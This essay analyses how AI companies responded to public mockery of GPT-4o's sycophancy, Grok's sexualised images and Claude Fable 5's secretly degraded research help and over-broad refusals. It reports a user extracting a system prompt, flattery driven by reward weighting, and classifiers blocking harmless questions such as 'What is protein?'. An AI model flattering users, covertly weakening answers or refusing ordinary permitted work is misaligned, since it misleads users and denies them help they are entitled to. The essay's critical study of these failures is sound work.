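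OpenAI's first fix was to rewrite the system prompt on Sunday night. It replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison obtained both texts from a user who had tricked the model into revealing them, and at first he thought the old wording had caused the problem. OpenAI later confirmed that it had not, and that the new prompt was a temporary measure until the rollback was complete.

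In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised changes to training, more guardrails, wider user testing and a choice of personalities. Willison called the post "relatively thin". It left out which training signal had changed, whether anybody had noticed the fault before launch, and why the company had gone ahead. OpenAI covered all of this in a postmortem on May 2, which Willison compared to the reports that engineers write after a service outage.

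OpenAI explained in the postmortem that it first trains a model on examples of good answers and then improves it by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal from users' ratings and the other changes in the April update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the failure in combination.

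An invented example shows how two training changes that look safe separately can together favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' immediate approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Training favours the honest answer as long as *w* is below one third. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size would also look safe if engineers tested it alone. Together they raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

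User ratings may not be the main source of flattery in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. Training on people's preferences added little or none. Two kinds of flattering behaviour, validating the user and avoiding direct answers, rose sharply at the earlier stage, when the models learned from example answers. Some sycophancy was present before either stage. OpenAI's account could still be right, since thumbs-up data from live users may have a stronger effect than ordinary preference training. But the results suggest that a model would still tend to flatter if that data were removed.

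OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to a small trial with users than to its expert testers' doubts. OpenAI explains that the safety tests that could stop a launch didn't catch the problem either, because they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how clear those doubts were. According to the postmortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. A new test might be enough if nobody had recognised the problem, but if staff had identified it and been overruled,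 OpenAI also needed to change who could stop a release.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the trial carried so much weight because OpenAI treated the rate at which users returned as an important measure of success. The winning version, known inside the company as HH, made users more likely to come back every day. In the postmortem, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" among the things that trials measure but doesn't say that HH had increased usage.

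OpenAI's rollback removed the extreme version that people had joked about, but it fixed less than it seemed to. The company restored GG, a version from late March, even though chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG stayed the default for hundreds of millions of people.

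OpenAI had responded more slowly to private warnings. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and OpenAI kept the model in place. By the end of a weekend of public mockery, OpenAI had rewritten the prompt and decided to withdraw the update. This is not a controlled comparison, because the faults were not equally severe, but it suggests that publicity mattered. The main alternative explanation is that OpenAI acted on its own data, since it says it spent the weekend monitoring usage and internal signals as well as user feedback.

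### What became of OpenAI's promises

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a launch, and said that testers' impressions alone could block one. It planned to give some updates to volunteers first, and it would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can see part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, lists less sycophancy among the model's main advances. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives separate safety scores for the May and June 2026 updates of an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, so the company now reports on some changes between major releases. The safety report for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI lists that evaluation among precautions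 against cyberattacks and misaligned behaviour, so it is weak evidence about flattery. None of these documents identifies a launch that OpenAI stopped because testers disliked a model's personality, which would be the best proof that the company enforces the rule.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface and found that GPT-5 flattered less and disagreed more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The study also repeated another group's tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API less than two months later and got the opposite pattern of results, so a single outside test is a poor guide to whether a fix has lasted.

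The wider evidence does not settle whether OpenAI improved because of what happened in April. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports tests of 102 models from 17 companies and finds no trend towards more sycophancy over time. About 73% of the models were less sycophantic than the study's baseline, the average of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. But according to Gubailovsky's Russian article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, a Stanford study found that the tendency to agree with users has grown, even though nearly half of the known weaknesses in language models disappear, on average 16 months after researchers first describe them. On either account, a well-known embarrassment at one company did not bring a lasting decline in sycophancy across the industry.

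In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for Google's models rises from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then falls to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Sycophancy can evidently rise and fall between generations, so a lower level in GPT-5 need not be a response to jokes. But Google may have watched what happened to OpenAI and taken more care with its next model.

OpenAI had other reasons to make GPT-5 less flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already linked the heaviest use to the worst mental and social outcomes. The first wrongful-death lawsuit that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report came in August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, so it was probably too late to affect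 the model's training.

The commercial incentive behind the April failure remained after the reforms. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and by October Altman was offering friendlier personalities. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange" and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. Some people still use the old joke, and TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports complaints that the flattery is as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five tests did not support them.

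### Grok's paywall and the wider limits, January 2026

The Grok scandal involved much more serious harm than silly pictures or excessive praise. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, spent 24 hours counting the images that Grok's account posted on X, and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody. Five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour, Nolan reported. The Internet Watch Foundation, which traces images of child abuse, confirmed that people had used Grok to make criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

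Two design decisions made this possible. Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would put the people in photographs into revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. It also posted the results on X itself, where the victim and everyone else could see them. A structural fix would have had to change which images Grok produced, wherever people used it.

xAI first described the problem as an "isolated" lapse, Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) recalls. Musk threatened users who made illegal content with consequences. The paywall of January 9 followed the same reasoning, since X holds the names and card details of its subscribers and could in theory identify offenders. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts making sexualised images of her already belonged to verified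 users. St. Clair had been among the people mocking Gemini two years earlier.

The paywall also covered less than its wording suggested. It stopped non-subscribers from asking for an image in a public reply to Grok, but they could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, by pressing and holding an image in X's app, or in the separate Grok app. TechSpot inferred that X wanted a quick fix that would keep controversial edits out of the public feed.

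Some of the reaction was ordinary joking, such as a popular post that contrasted the flying cars people in 1960 had expected by 2026 with a request for Grok to put a man in a bikini. Most of it was anger, though, and even the scorn came with a threat of regulatory action. A Downing Street spokesperson called the paywall "insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence", said it proved that X could "move swiftly when it wants to", and promised to support any action by the media regulator, Ofcom.

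On January 14, X announced that it was banning all users, including paying subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X did not mention the separate app in the ban. It also said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the notice quoted by DW. Image creation through the Grok account remained limited to paying subscribers.

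The Washington Times (2026) reported the next day that several outlets had found the block not yet working, and TechSpot wrote that people could reportedly bypass it easily. Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on February 3. They found that Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualised images, but that the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned it that the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. The new limits had spared many victims further public exposure but had not reliably changed what Grok would do in a private conversation.

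Pressure from regulators explains the timing of the Grok paywall at least as well as ridicule does. Ofcom asked X for an urgent explanation on Monday, January 5, and began an accelerated assessment, according to heise's *British government on handling Musk's AI Grok*. On Thursday the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and on Friday X introduced the paywall. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and can ask a court to block its service, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk's Grok App Restricts AI Image Editing Tool After Backlash*. A Commission spokesperson dismissed the paywall at once, saying the Commission did not want to see the images, "paid membership or unpaid membership".

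The wording of the January 14 notice suggests, more clearly than the dates do, that X was responding mainly to legal pressure. X limited one of its restrictions to places where the images are illegal. A company trying to escape mockery would have little reason to do that, because people can laugh at a picture from any country, but a company trying to avoid penalties would start where it could face them. St. Clair similarly thought X had introduced the paywall "in anticipation of more law enforcement inquiries". Ridicule probably helped to show that the paywall would satisfy nobody, and may have brought it to an end sooner. The legal threat was harder for X to ignore, and it continued after the jokes. Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* reports that 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent further abuse and that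 California's sent a cease-and-desist letter.

X had reacted more drastically in the summer of 2025, when it temporarily shut Grok down completely after the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler, according to heise. X had not done the same over the sexualised images by the time it introduced the paywall. Like the paywall, a shutdown would not have repaired the model, but it would have blocked every way of generating such images while engineers worked on the cause.

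### Speed, depth and rival explanations

The times in the table run from different starting points, because the three faults reached the public in different ways.

| | Gemini | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | Paused all pictures of people | Rewrote the system prompt | Restricted public image requests to subscribers |
| Time taken | Three weeks from launch, one day from Google's admission | Two days from the end of the rollout | About a week from the start of the outcry |
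| Later changes | New model after six months, reorganised safety teams | Rollback, new release rules, less flattering model in August | Editing ban for all users on X after five more days |
| Fault that remained | Narrow range of people by default | Milder flattery in the restored version | Sexualised images in private chats |
| Main rival to ridicule | Plain inaccuracy and political pressure | Usage data and testers' doubts | Regulators |

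Each company first made a change that anyone could check on a screen, which is what we would expect if ridicule favours quick patches. This is weak evidence, because a company that feared a regulator or had noticed its own mistake would probably have started the same way. The cases are also famous partly because the companies changed their products. Cases in which ridicule had no effect are less well documented.

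The theory fits the deeper repairs less well. If lasting repairs depended on formal pressure, xAI should have made the most thorough one, but its repair was the shallowest of the three when Reuters tested it. OpenAI, by contrast, announced new release rules within a week, before any of the lawsuits. One possible reason for the difference is that Google and OpenAI accepted that their products were at fault, whereas xAI answered reporters with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies". Another is that regulators can take months to force a change, and Reuters ran its test only 25 days after the paywall.

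The faults that remained have more in common, because all three companies dealt first with what outsiders could easily share, and the less visible part of each problem lasted longer. When an image generator draws a hundred white farmers, any single picture gives people little to laugh at. A screenshot of mild flattery isn't striking, and only the user sees an image made in a private chat. Ridicule would lead companies to fix the faults that are easiest to share first, but in Grok's case so would sensible priorities, because a sexualised image does more harm when thousands of people see it.

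Of the three cases, GPT-4o is the best evidence that mockery itself can change what a company does. Users could only complain or leave, and OpenAI reversed the launch within four days even though its own trial results had supported it. But the effect was limited. OpenAI replaced the version people were mocking with the previous one, which its chief executive had also called too sycophantic, and kept that version in place until August.

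## Safeguards mocked as too strict

Claude Fable 5 drew scorn for withholding help, unlike Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, which drew scorn for their output. Within a day of its release on June 9, 2026, AI researchers were attacking Anthropic for secretly limiting the model's help with their work, and other users were complaining that its classifiers blocked harmless questions. Anthropic responded to the researchers in about two days and loosened its biology classifier after about two months, but it kept both safeguards.

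Removing all of Fable 5's safeguards would have been drastic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 is the same trained model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because of its skill at hacking and biology. The safeguards separate the two, so removing them would have made Mythos 5 available to everyone.

### The hidden limit

Page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card (safety report) described a limit on help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for a model's initial training, building systems that spread training across many computers, and designing AI chips.

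When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers (distillation), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. For requests about AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user.

Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, quoted the original passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The passage listed three methods. Anthropic could rewrite the request before the model received it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of its parameters.

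Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to wording preserved in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company feared helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it admitted it didn't know how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also work against people who ignored the terms.

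### What the critics objected to

The secrecy caused the most anger. Goldman reported that critics felt a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse. A researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not know whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, others worried that academics would no longer be able to measure the model's abilities or use it for public-interest research.

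Mowshowitz replied that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways that users can't see, for example to keep its models from producing sexual or violent material. The comparison is only partly convincing, because few people depend on a chatbot's sexual or violent material for their work, but an engineer could spend weeks building on a deliberately weakened answer.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not Anthropic disclosed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work, but everyone else should have access to it. The most advanced company would then stop pulling ahead. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly. He was suspicious of the AI research limit because Anthropic had handled it differently,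 which made it look like a way to protect the company's lead.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was more concerned about the damage to other safety measures. He told followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If people believe that, they will also distrust safeguards unrelated to competition.

Goldman found that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic had joined in the criticism, so the company could not dismiss all of it as hostility. Mowshowitz, who defended most of Fable 5's safeguards, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using the model to build their own. But he called the hidden method "a no good, very bad move" and said the company should have known it was unacceptable.

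This episode drew less joking than the Gemini or GPT-4o cases. Behnam Neyshabur mocked the restricted model by imitating it, but reporters mostly quoted angry comments or arguments. The episode is therefore better evidence about the effect of expert outcry than about the effect of mockery.

### Visible but still in place

Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the release. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it promised that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 would receive a reason for each refusal. On June 11 Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

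Anthropic kept the restriction and added a reason for it. The original passage was about AI developers in general, but the spokesperson Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted spoke of foreign adversaries. The spokesperson said the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their own chips.

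The new notice addressed the complaint about secrecy and let academics tell Fable 5's answers from those of Opus 4.8. It did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic could still use its best model for work that it restricted for others. Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly but wrote that the change did not fully restore trust. Mowshowitz graded the reversal "A+" and Anthropic's explanation "B-" because he wanted the company to take more responsibility for how the mistake had happened.

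This was a structural fix for the complaint about secrecy, because Anthropic replaced the mechanism that had kept users uninformed. It offered people who opposed the restriction itself only a disclosure.

Anthropic could act this fast partly because it already had a visible alternative. Its classifiers were passing requests on other subjects to Opus 4.8, so it could do the same for AI development. On release day, Lambert had asked why there was no classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and Anthropic introduced almost exactly that. It may have reached the idea independently, but the match suggests that the critics' arguments influenced the form of the fix. Anthropic could learn from a joke about cancer research that people were unhappy, but not what to build.

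The company also had commercial reasons to settle the matter. About a week before the release, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and the developers who criticized it were also its customers. According to Anthropic's system card, early prototypes of the hidden method had also led to repeated failures in the model's reasoning, although the company had dealt with the resulting signs of distress before launch.

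### Why a visible limit may block more

Anthropic defended its original decision by arguing that hidden safeguards can be narrower. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a forbidden request until it gets through, so the company must block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic said that a hidden limit had allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. It apologised for making the wrong choice but did not withdraw this reasoning.

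Suppose an attacker probes a classifier by rewording a forbidden request, and each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 50 versions succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. If the safeguard is visible, the attacker knows immediately which version worked. To cut the 92% to about 22%, the company would have to reduce the chance for each version to 0.5%, probably by blocking many more borderline requests.

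If the limit were hidden, the same attacker would receive 50 plausible answers and would have to test them to find out which were good. That would take longer, but a well-funded rival could still do it, for instance by running the code Fable 5 had written.

Mowshowitz accepted that visible limits are easier to evade, but argued that Anthropic had counted only the requests that its safeguard affected. Users who know that a company may secretly weaken their answers will suspect any odd answer about machine learning. He reasoned that if a hidden limit is triggered by 0.03% of requests but users worry about 3% of requests, the worry does more harm than a visible limit that triggers ten times as often. Users who trigger the visible limit still get an answer from Opus 4.8, and they know which model it came from.

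Users also couldn't check the 0.03% estimate because the safeguard was hidden. Mowshowitz saw many people confidently claim that the true figure must be much higher. A company may hide a safeguard to keep it narrow, but then it can't easily prove to users that the safeguard is narrow.

The later evidence fits Mowshowitz's view better than Anthropic's, but it is thin. When Anthropic announced the change, it warned that users might see more false positives. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page covering Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, lists AI development, biology and distillation as the three categories with the lowest false positive rates. Anthropic doesn't give the rates or compare them with the hidden version's, so the visible limit could still block more harmless work than the original did.

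According to the help page, Anthropic also charges for requests that it blocks in these three categories, even though the user receives no answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), a thousand blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $10, which is unlikely to deter a rival AI company. People whose harmless requests trigger the classifier by mistake also pay the charge.

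### The blocked "hello"

The visible safeguards were much easier to joke about. The day after the release, the technology news site The Register published *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), which reported that customers were seeing Fable 5 refuse harmless questions. When Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the classifier passed the question to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz found that he could not ask Fable 5 about its own system card. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

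According to Anthropic's help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, not just the latest message. This includes files, web search results and anything stored in memory about the user. A biologist could in principle type "hello" and trigger a block because of an attached document. A screenshot of the greeting would not show the cause, and the user might not realise it either.

These mistakes came from the new classifiers, not the main model. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 very rarely refused the ordinary harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. The company could therefore reduce the false positives by changing the classifiers, without retraining the model.

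Anthropic may have corrected some of the most embarrassing mistakes almost at once. By the time Understanding AI published its article, Fable 5 was answering the protein question normally. Anthropic might have patched that question after seeing complaints, or made a broader adjustment. It might also have changed nothing, since the question was tested only once on each day and the classifier may behave inconsistently.

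Critics and defenders of the blocks could both cite figures, because Anthropic and outside testers had measured different things. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers the visible fallbacks, while the 0.03% estimate covers only the hidden limit on AI development and is a share of traffic.

The share of sessions affected by a safeguard will usually be higher than the share of requests affected, because one request that triggers a classifier is enough to affect a whole session. If each request has an independent chance *p* of triggering the classifier, and a session contains *n* requests, the chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.05% and a session has 100 requests, that chance is about 4.9%. A company could describe this hypothetical safeguard as affecting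 one request in 2,000 or nearly one session in 20. Mowshowitz blurred this distinction when he wrote that the safeguards fired on something like 5% of a person's queries.

Users also vary widely around the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected results from independent organisations that tested Fable 5 around its release. The table lists these results beside Anthropic's own figures.

| Unit counted | Measured by | Share affected |
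|---|---|---|
| Traffic subject to the hidden limit | Anthropic (estimate) | About 0.03% |
| Sessions with a fallback | Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Tasks in the Intelligence Index, a set of 10 tests | Artificial Analysis | About 8% |
| Attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test | Anthropic | 20.9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks | The test's evaluators | About 35% |
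| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because tests of advanced models include far more tasks in difficult science and programming than ordinary conversations do, and so trigger the classifiers more often. Someone who used Fable 5 to edit letters might never see a fallback, while a biologist might see one on almost every request.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, found that the blocks affected some tests far more than others. Its overall score for Fable 5 was 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 74.92% when Vals AI counted every block as a failure. The same change cut the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

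The fallback made these blocks less disruptive than refusals, because Opus 4.8 could answer most of the science questions correctly. The blocks were still a loss for people who had chosen Fable 5 for its ability in those subjects. Mowshowitz argued that these people were comparing Fable 5 with the wrong alternative, because Anthropic was never going to release Mythos 5 to everyone. Without the safeguards, they would have had Opus 4.8 for all their requests.

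This is a good reason to prefer an overcautious release to no release, but a weaker defence of particular mistakes, such as blocking "What is protein?", which protects nobody. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic should improve the classifiers quickly, and observed that excessive countermeasures make safety unpopular.

### Looser on biology, stricter on security

Anthropic had deliberately made the biology block too broad. Its earlier models refused only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, and the company was no longer confident that this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although it had no specific training for the task. This ability is useful for gene therapy, which uses such viruses to deliver treatments, but it could also help somebody design a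 dangerous virus.

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise classifier. In its August announcement, it estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It chose instead to block almost all biology and accept the complaints, which gave everyone else access sooner. The false positives that people mocked therefore resulted partly from the decision to launch early.

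The company introduced the retrained classifier 58 days after the release, on August 6. It let through far more everyday questions, such as requests to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or explain biology to a student. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet suitable for professional biology research or drug development.

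This update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says it refined the safeguard, but outsiders can't confirm that without knowing what share of harmful requests it misses.

Blocked biology requests also now went to a better substitute, Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests continued to go to Opus 4.8. A company can reduce the harm from false positives by improving the fallback model as well as by making fewer mistakes. A count of fallbacks wouldn't reflect that improvement, and users would probably still post examples of ridiculous ones.

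Anthropic had promised the August update on release day, so mockery did not set its direction, but it could have influenced the timing. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking had become "a running joke", and Anthropic said it knew the broad block would frustrate legitimate users. But the company spent several weeks on the new classifier, which suggests that it wanted to do more than stop the jokes.

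The jokes continued after the update. Constantin quoted one person's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The security safeguards, by contrast, became stricter. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department responded on June 12 to a reported way around those safeguards by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to the same article. Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic had trained in the meantime.

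Programmers soon had new complaints. *False Positives* describes a case in which Fable 5 switched to Opus before looking for unused lines in a program. Ordinary programming terms such as "security", "hook" and "unsafe", which is a keyword in the language Rust, could trigger a block. A Reddit user complained, in a post republished as OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, that Opus 4.8 was answering all their questions about software security research.

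Anthropic did not loosen the security safeguards to the same extent. Its help page says that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can help with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users should expect "high fallback rates". The company doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before the model starts answering, and it doesn't include cybersecurity in its list of categories with the lowest false positive rates.

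The biology and cybersecurity classifiers offer a rough comparison within one product. Users complained about both, but Anthropic loosened the biology classifier and tightened the cybersecurity one. The government's intervention is the obvious explanation for the difference. If user complaints had had more influence, Anthropic would have had good reason to avoid a security classifier that flagged more routine programming.

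The comparison has weaknesses. Researchers had found a specific gap in the security safeguards, which would have been a reason to tighten them even without a government order. The biology classifier had at first blocked almost everything, so Anthropic had more room to improve it. Still, the security case is evidence that companies don't always loosen a strict safeguard when people mock it.

Anthropic kept both kinds of safeguard when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to the model's system card. Users can turn off the automatic switch to Opus, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. This gives them more control over the interruption but no access to what the safeguard protects.

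Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved biologists and other life science workers access to Claude models with more permissive safeguards. This can spare a vaccine researcher many false positives while leaving the public version strict. However, people must apply, Anthropic must judge them correctly, and the program does little for a student or hobbyist with a harmless question. Most people would still use the public version, so its mistakes would remain the ones most people see.

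### OpenAI's promise to relax ChatGPT

OpenAI provoked the opposite reaction in October 2025 by promising to loosen safeguards it had tightened over the preceding months. The family of a teenager who died by suicide had sued the company, and in September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into how chatbots could harm children and teenagers. OpenAI had introduced parental controls and begun building a system to predict users' ages and automatically apply stricter settings to anyone under 18.

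Sam Altman then announced that OpenAI would be able to "safely relax" most restrictions. According to Newsio's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t ‘moral police of the world’*, he said that the company had new tools and had mitigated serious mental health issues. Starting in December, ChatGPT would allow more kinds of content, including erotica, for age-verified adults.

The mention of erotica drew most of the attention, and Altman said the post "blew up" far more than he expected. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, asked OpenAI to reverse the decision. It argued that sexualised chatbots harm mental health and that the industry's safety standards were vague. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the plan to age ratings for films and said the company would still not allow things that harm other people.

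OpenAI promised to remove some restrictions for adults while keeping them for minors, so the plan depended on how well it could tell the two apart. Anthropic also proposed different limits for different people in its verification programme, but the consequences of a mistake are different. If OpenAI wrongly classifies a child as an adult, the child loses a protection, whereas a biologist whom Anthropic wrongly turns away can still use the ordinary version of Claude.

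Ridicule of strict safeguards probably did not cause OpenAI's promise to relax ChatGPT's restrictions. Users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT every day, so it had a commercial reason to make the product less restrictive. Altman said the restrictions could be relaxed because OpenAI could now handle the risks that had made them necessary. That would be a good reason if true, but his post gave the public no way to check it.

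Anthropic had withdrawn its hidden limit within a day, but the backlash did not make OpenAI do the same with its plan. Altman clarified the limits and defended the principle of treating adults like adults. One difference is that Anthropic's critics included many of the people who used its product for work, while a campaign group opposed to erotica could put little pressure on OpenAI by cancelling subscriptions. OpenAI also stood to gain from the change, whereas Anthropic was losing its customers' trust by keeping its limit secret.

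## What the AI incident databases show

Incident databases cover thousands of AI failures that few people remember, so researchers can use them to check whether famous cases involving Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok are typical.

Most of the evidence comes from three databases. Anyone can submit a news article to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review it and group it with other articles about the same event. Sean McGregor, who started it, wanted AI developers to learn from one another's failures as the aviation industry does. People also select the cases in the AIAAIC Repository, which covers controversies over algorithms and automation as well as AI. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor groups news reports in near real time.

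The AI incident databases consist mostly of press reports, unlike aviation databases, which contain the findings of specialist investigators. The AI databases are therefore better evidence of how companies responded in public than of why their products failed.

The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. Grok's sexualised images fit that description, but a classifier blocking a question about protein usually doesn't. The databases are therefore of little use for studying whether mockery makes companies remove safeguards.

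### Five official responses

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged articles that contain a response to an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database. Editors had tagged 163 of these reports, covering 48 incidents. Only five of the tagged reports (about 3%) contained an official response, defined as one that came from an organisation allegedly responsible for the AI system and directly acknowledged the incident. One sentence in the paper gives the number of tagged reports as 64, but 163 must be right, because five would be 8% of 64.

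Many of the other reports described the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Some quoted companies that had answered a journalist's questions, often by blaming somebody else. After *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of using AI to invent authors and write their articles, its publisher said a supplier had promised that the articles were written by humans.

The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about its abusive chatbot Tay, a company's report on a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre, and Google's first statement about Gemini's historical pictures. Richards and colleagues found that the organisations said they intended to learn, but did not disclose what they were learning or what they would do differently.

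This verdict fairly describes the companies' statements but leaves out some of what they did. Microsoft had quickly taken Tay offline, and Google later explained Gemini's failure and promised better launch processes. Judging a company by one tagged statement can miss its actions and later explanations.

Richards and colleagues found no sign that companies are more accountable when they are known to have both built and run the product. Incidents in which the same known organisation had developed and deployed the AI made up 45% of the database, but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes. For example, when fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the editors tagged 21 responses, showing reactions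 from parents, the school, police and politicians.

The comparison is weak evidence about companies because it counts those reactions as responses too. The numbers are also small. If 45% of the 48 incidents had involved a known organisation in both roles, there would have been about 22 such incidents. There were about 16, and the difference could be chance. A safer conclusion is that being identifiable is not enough to make a company answer for a failure.

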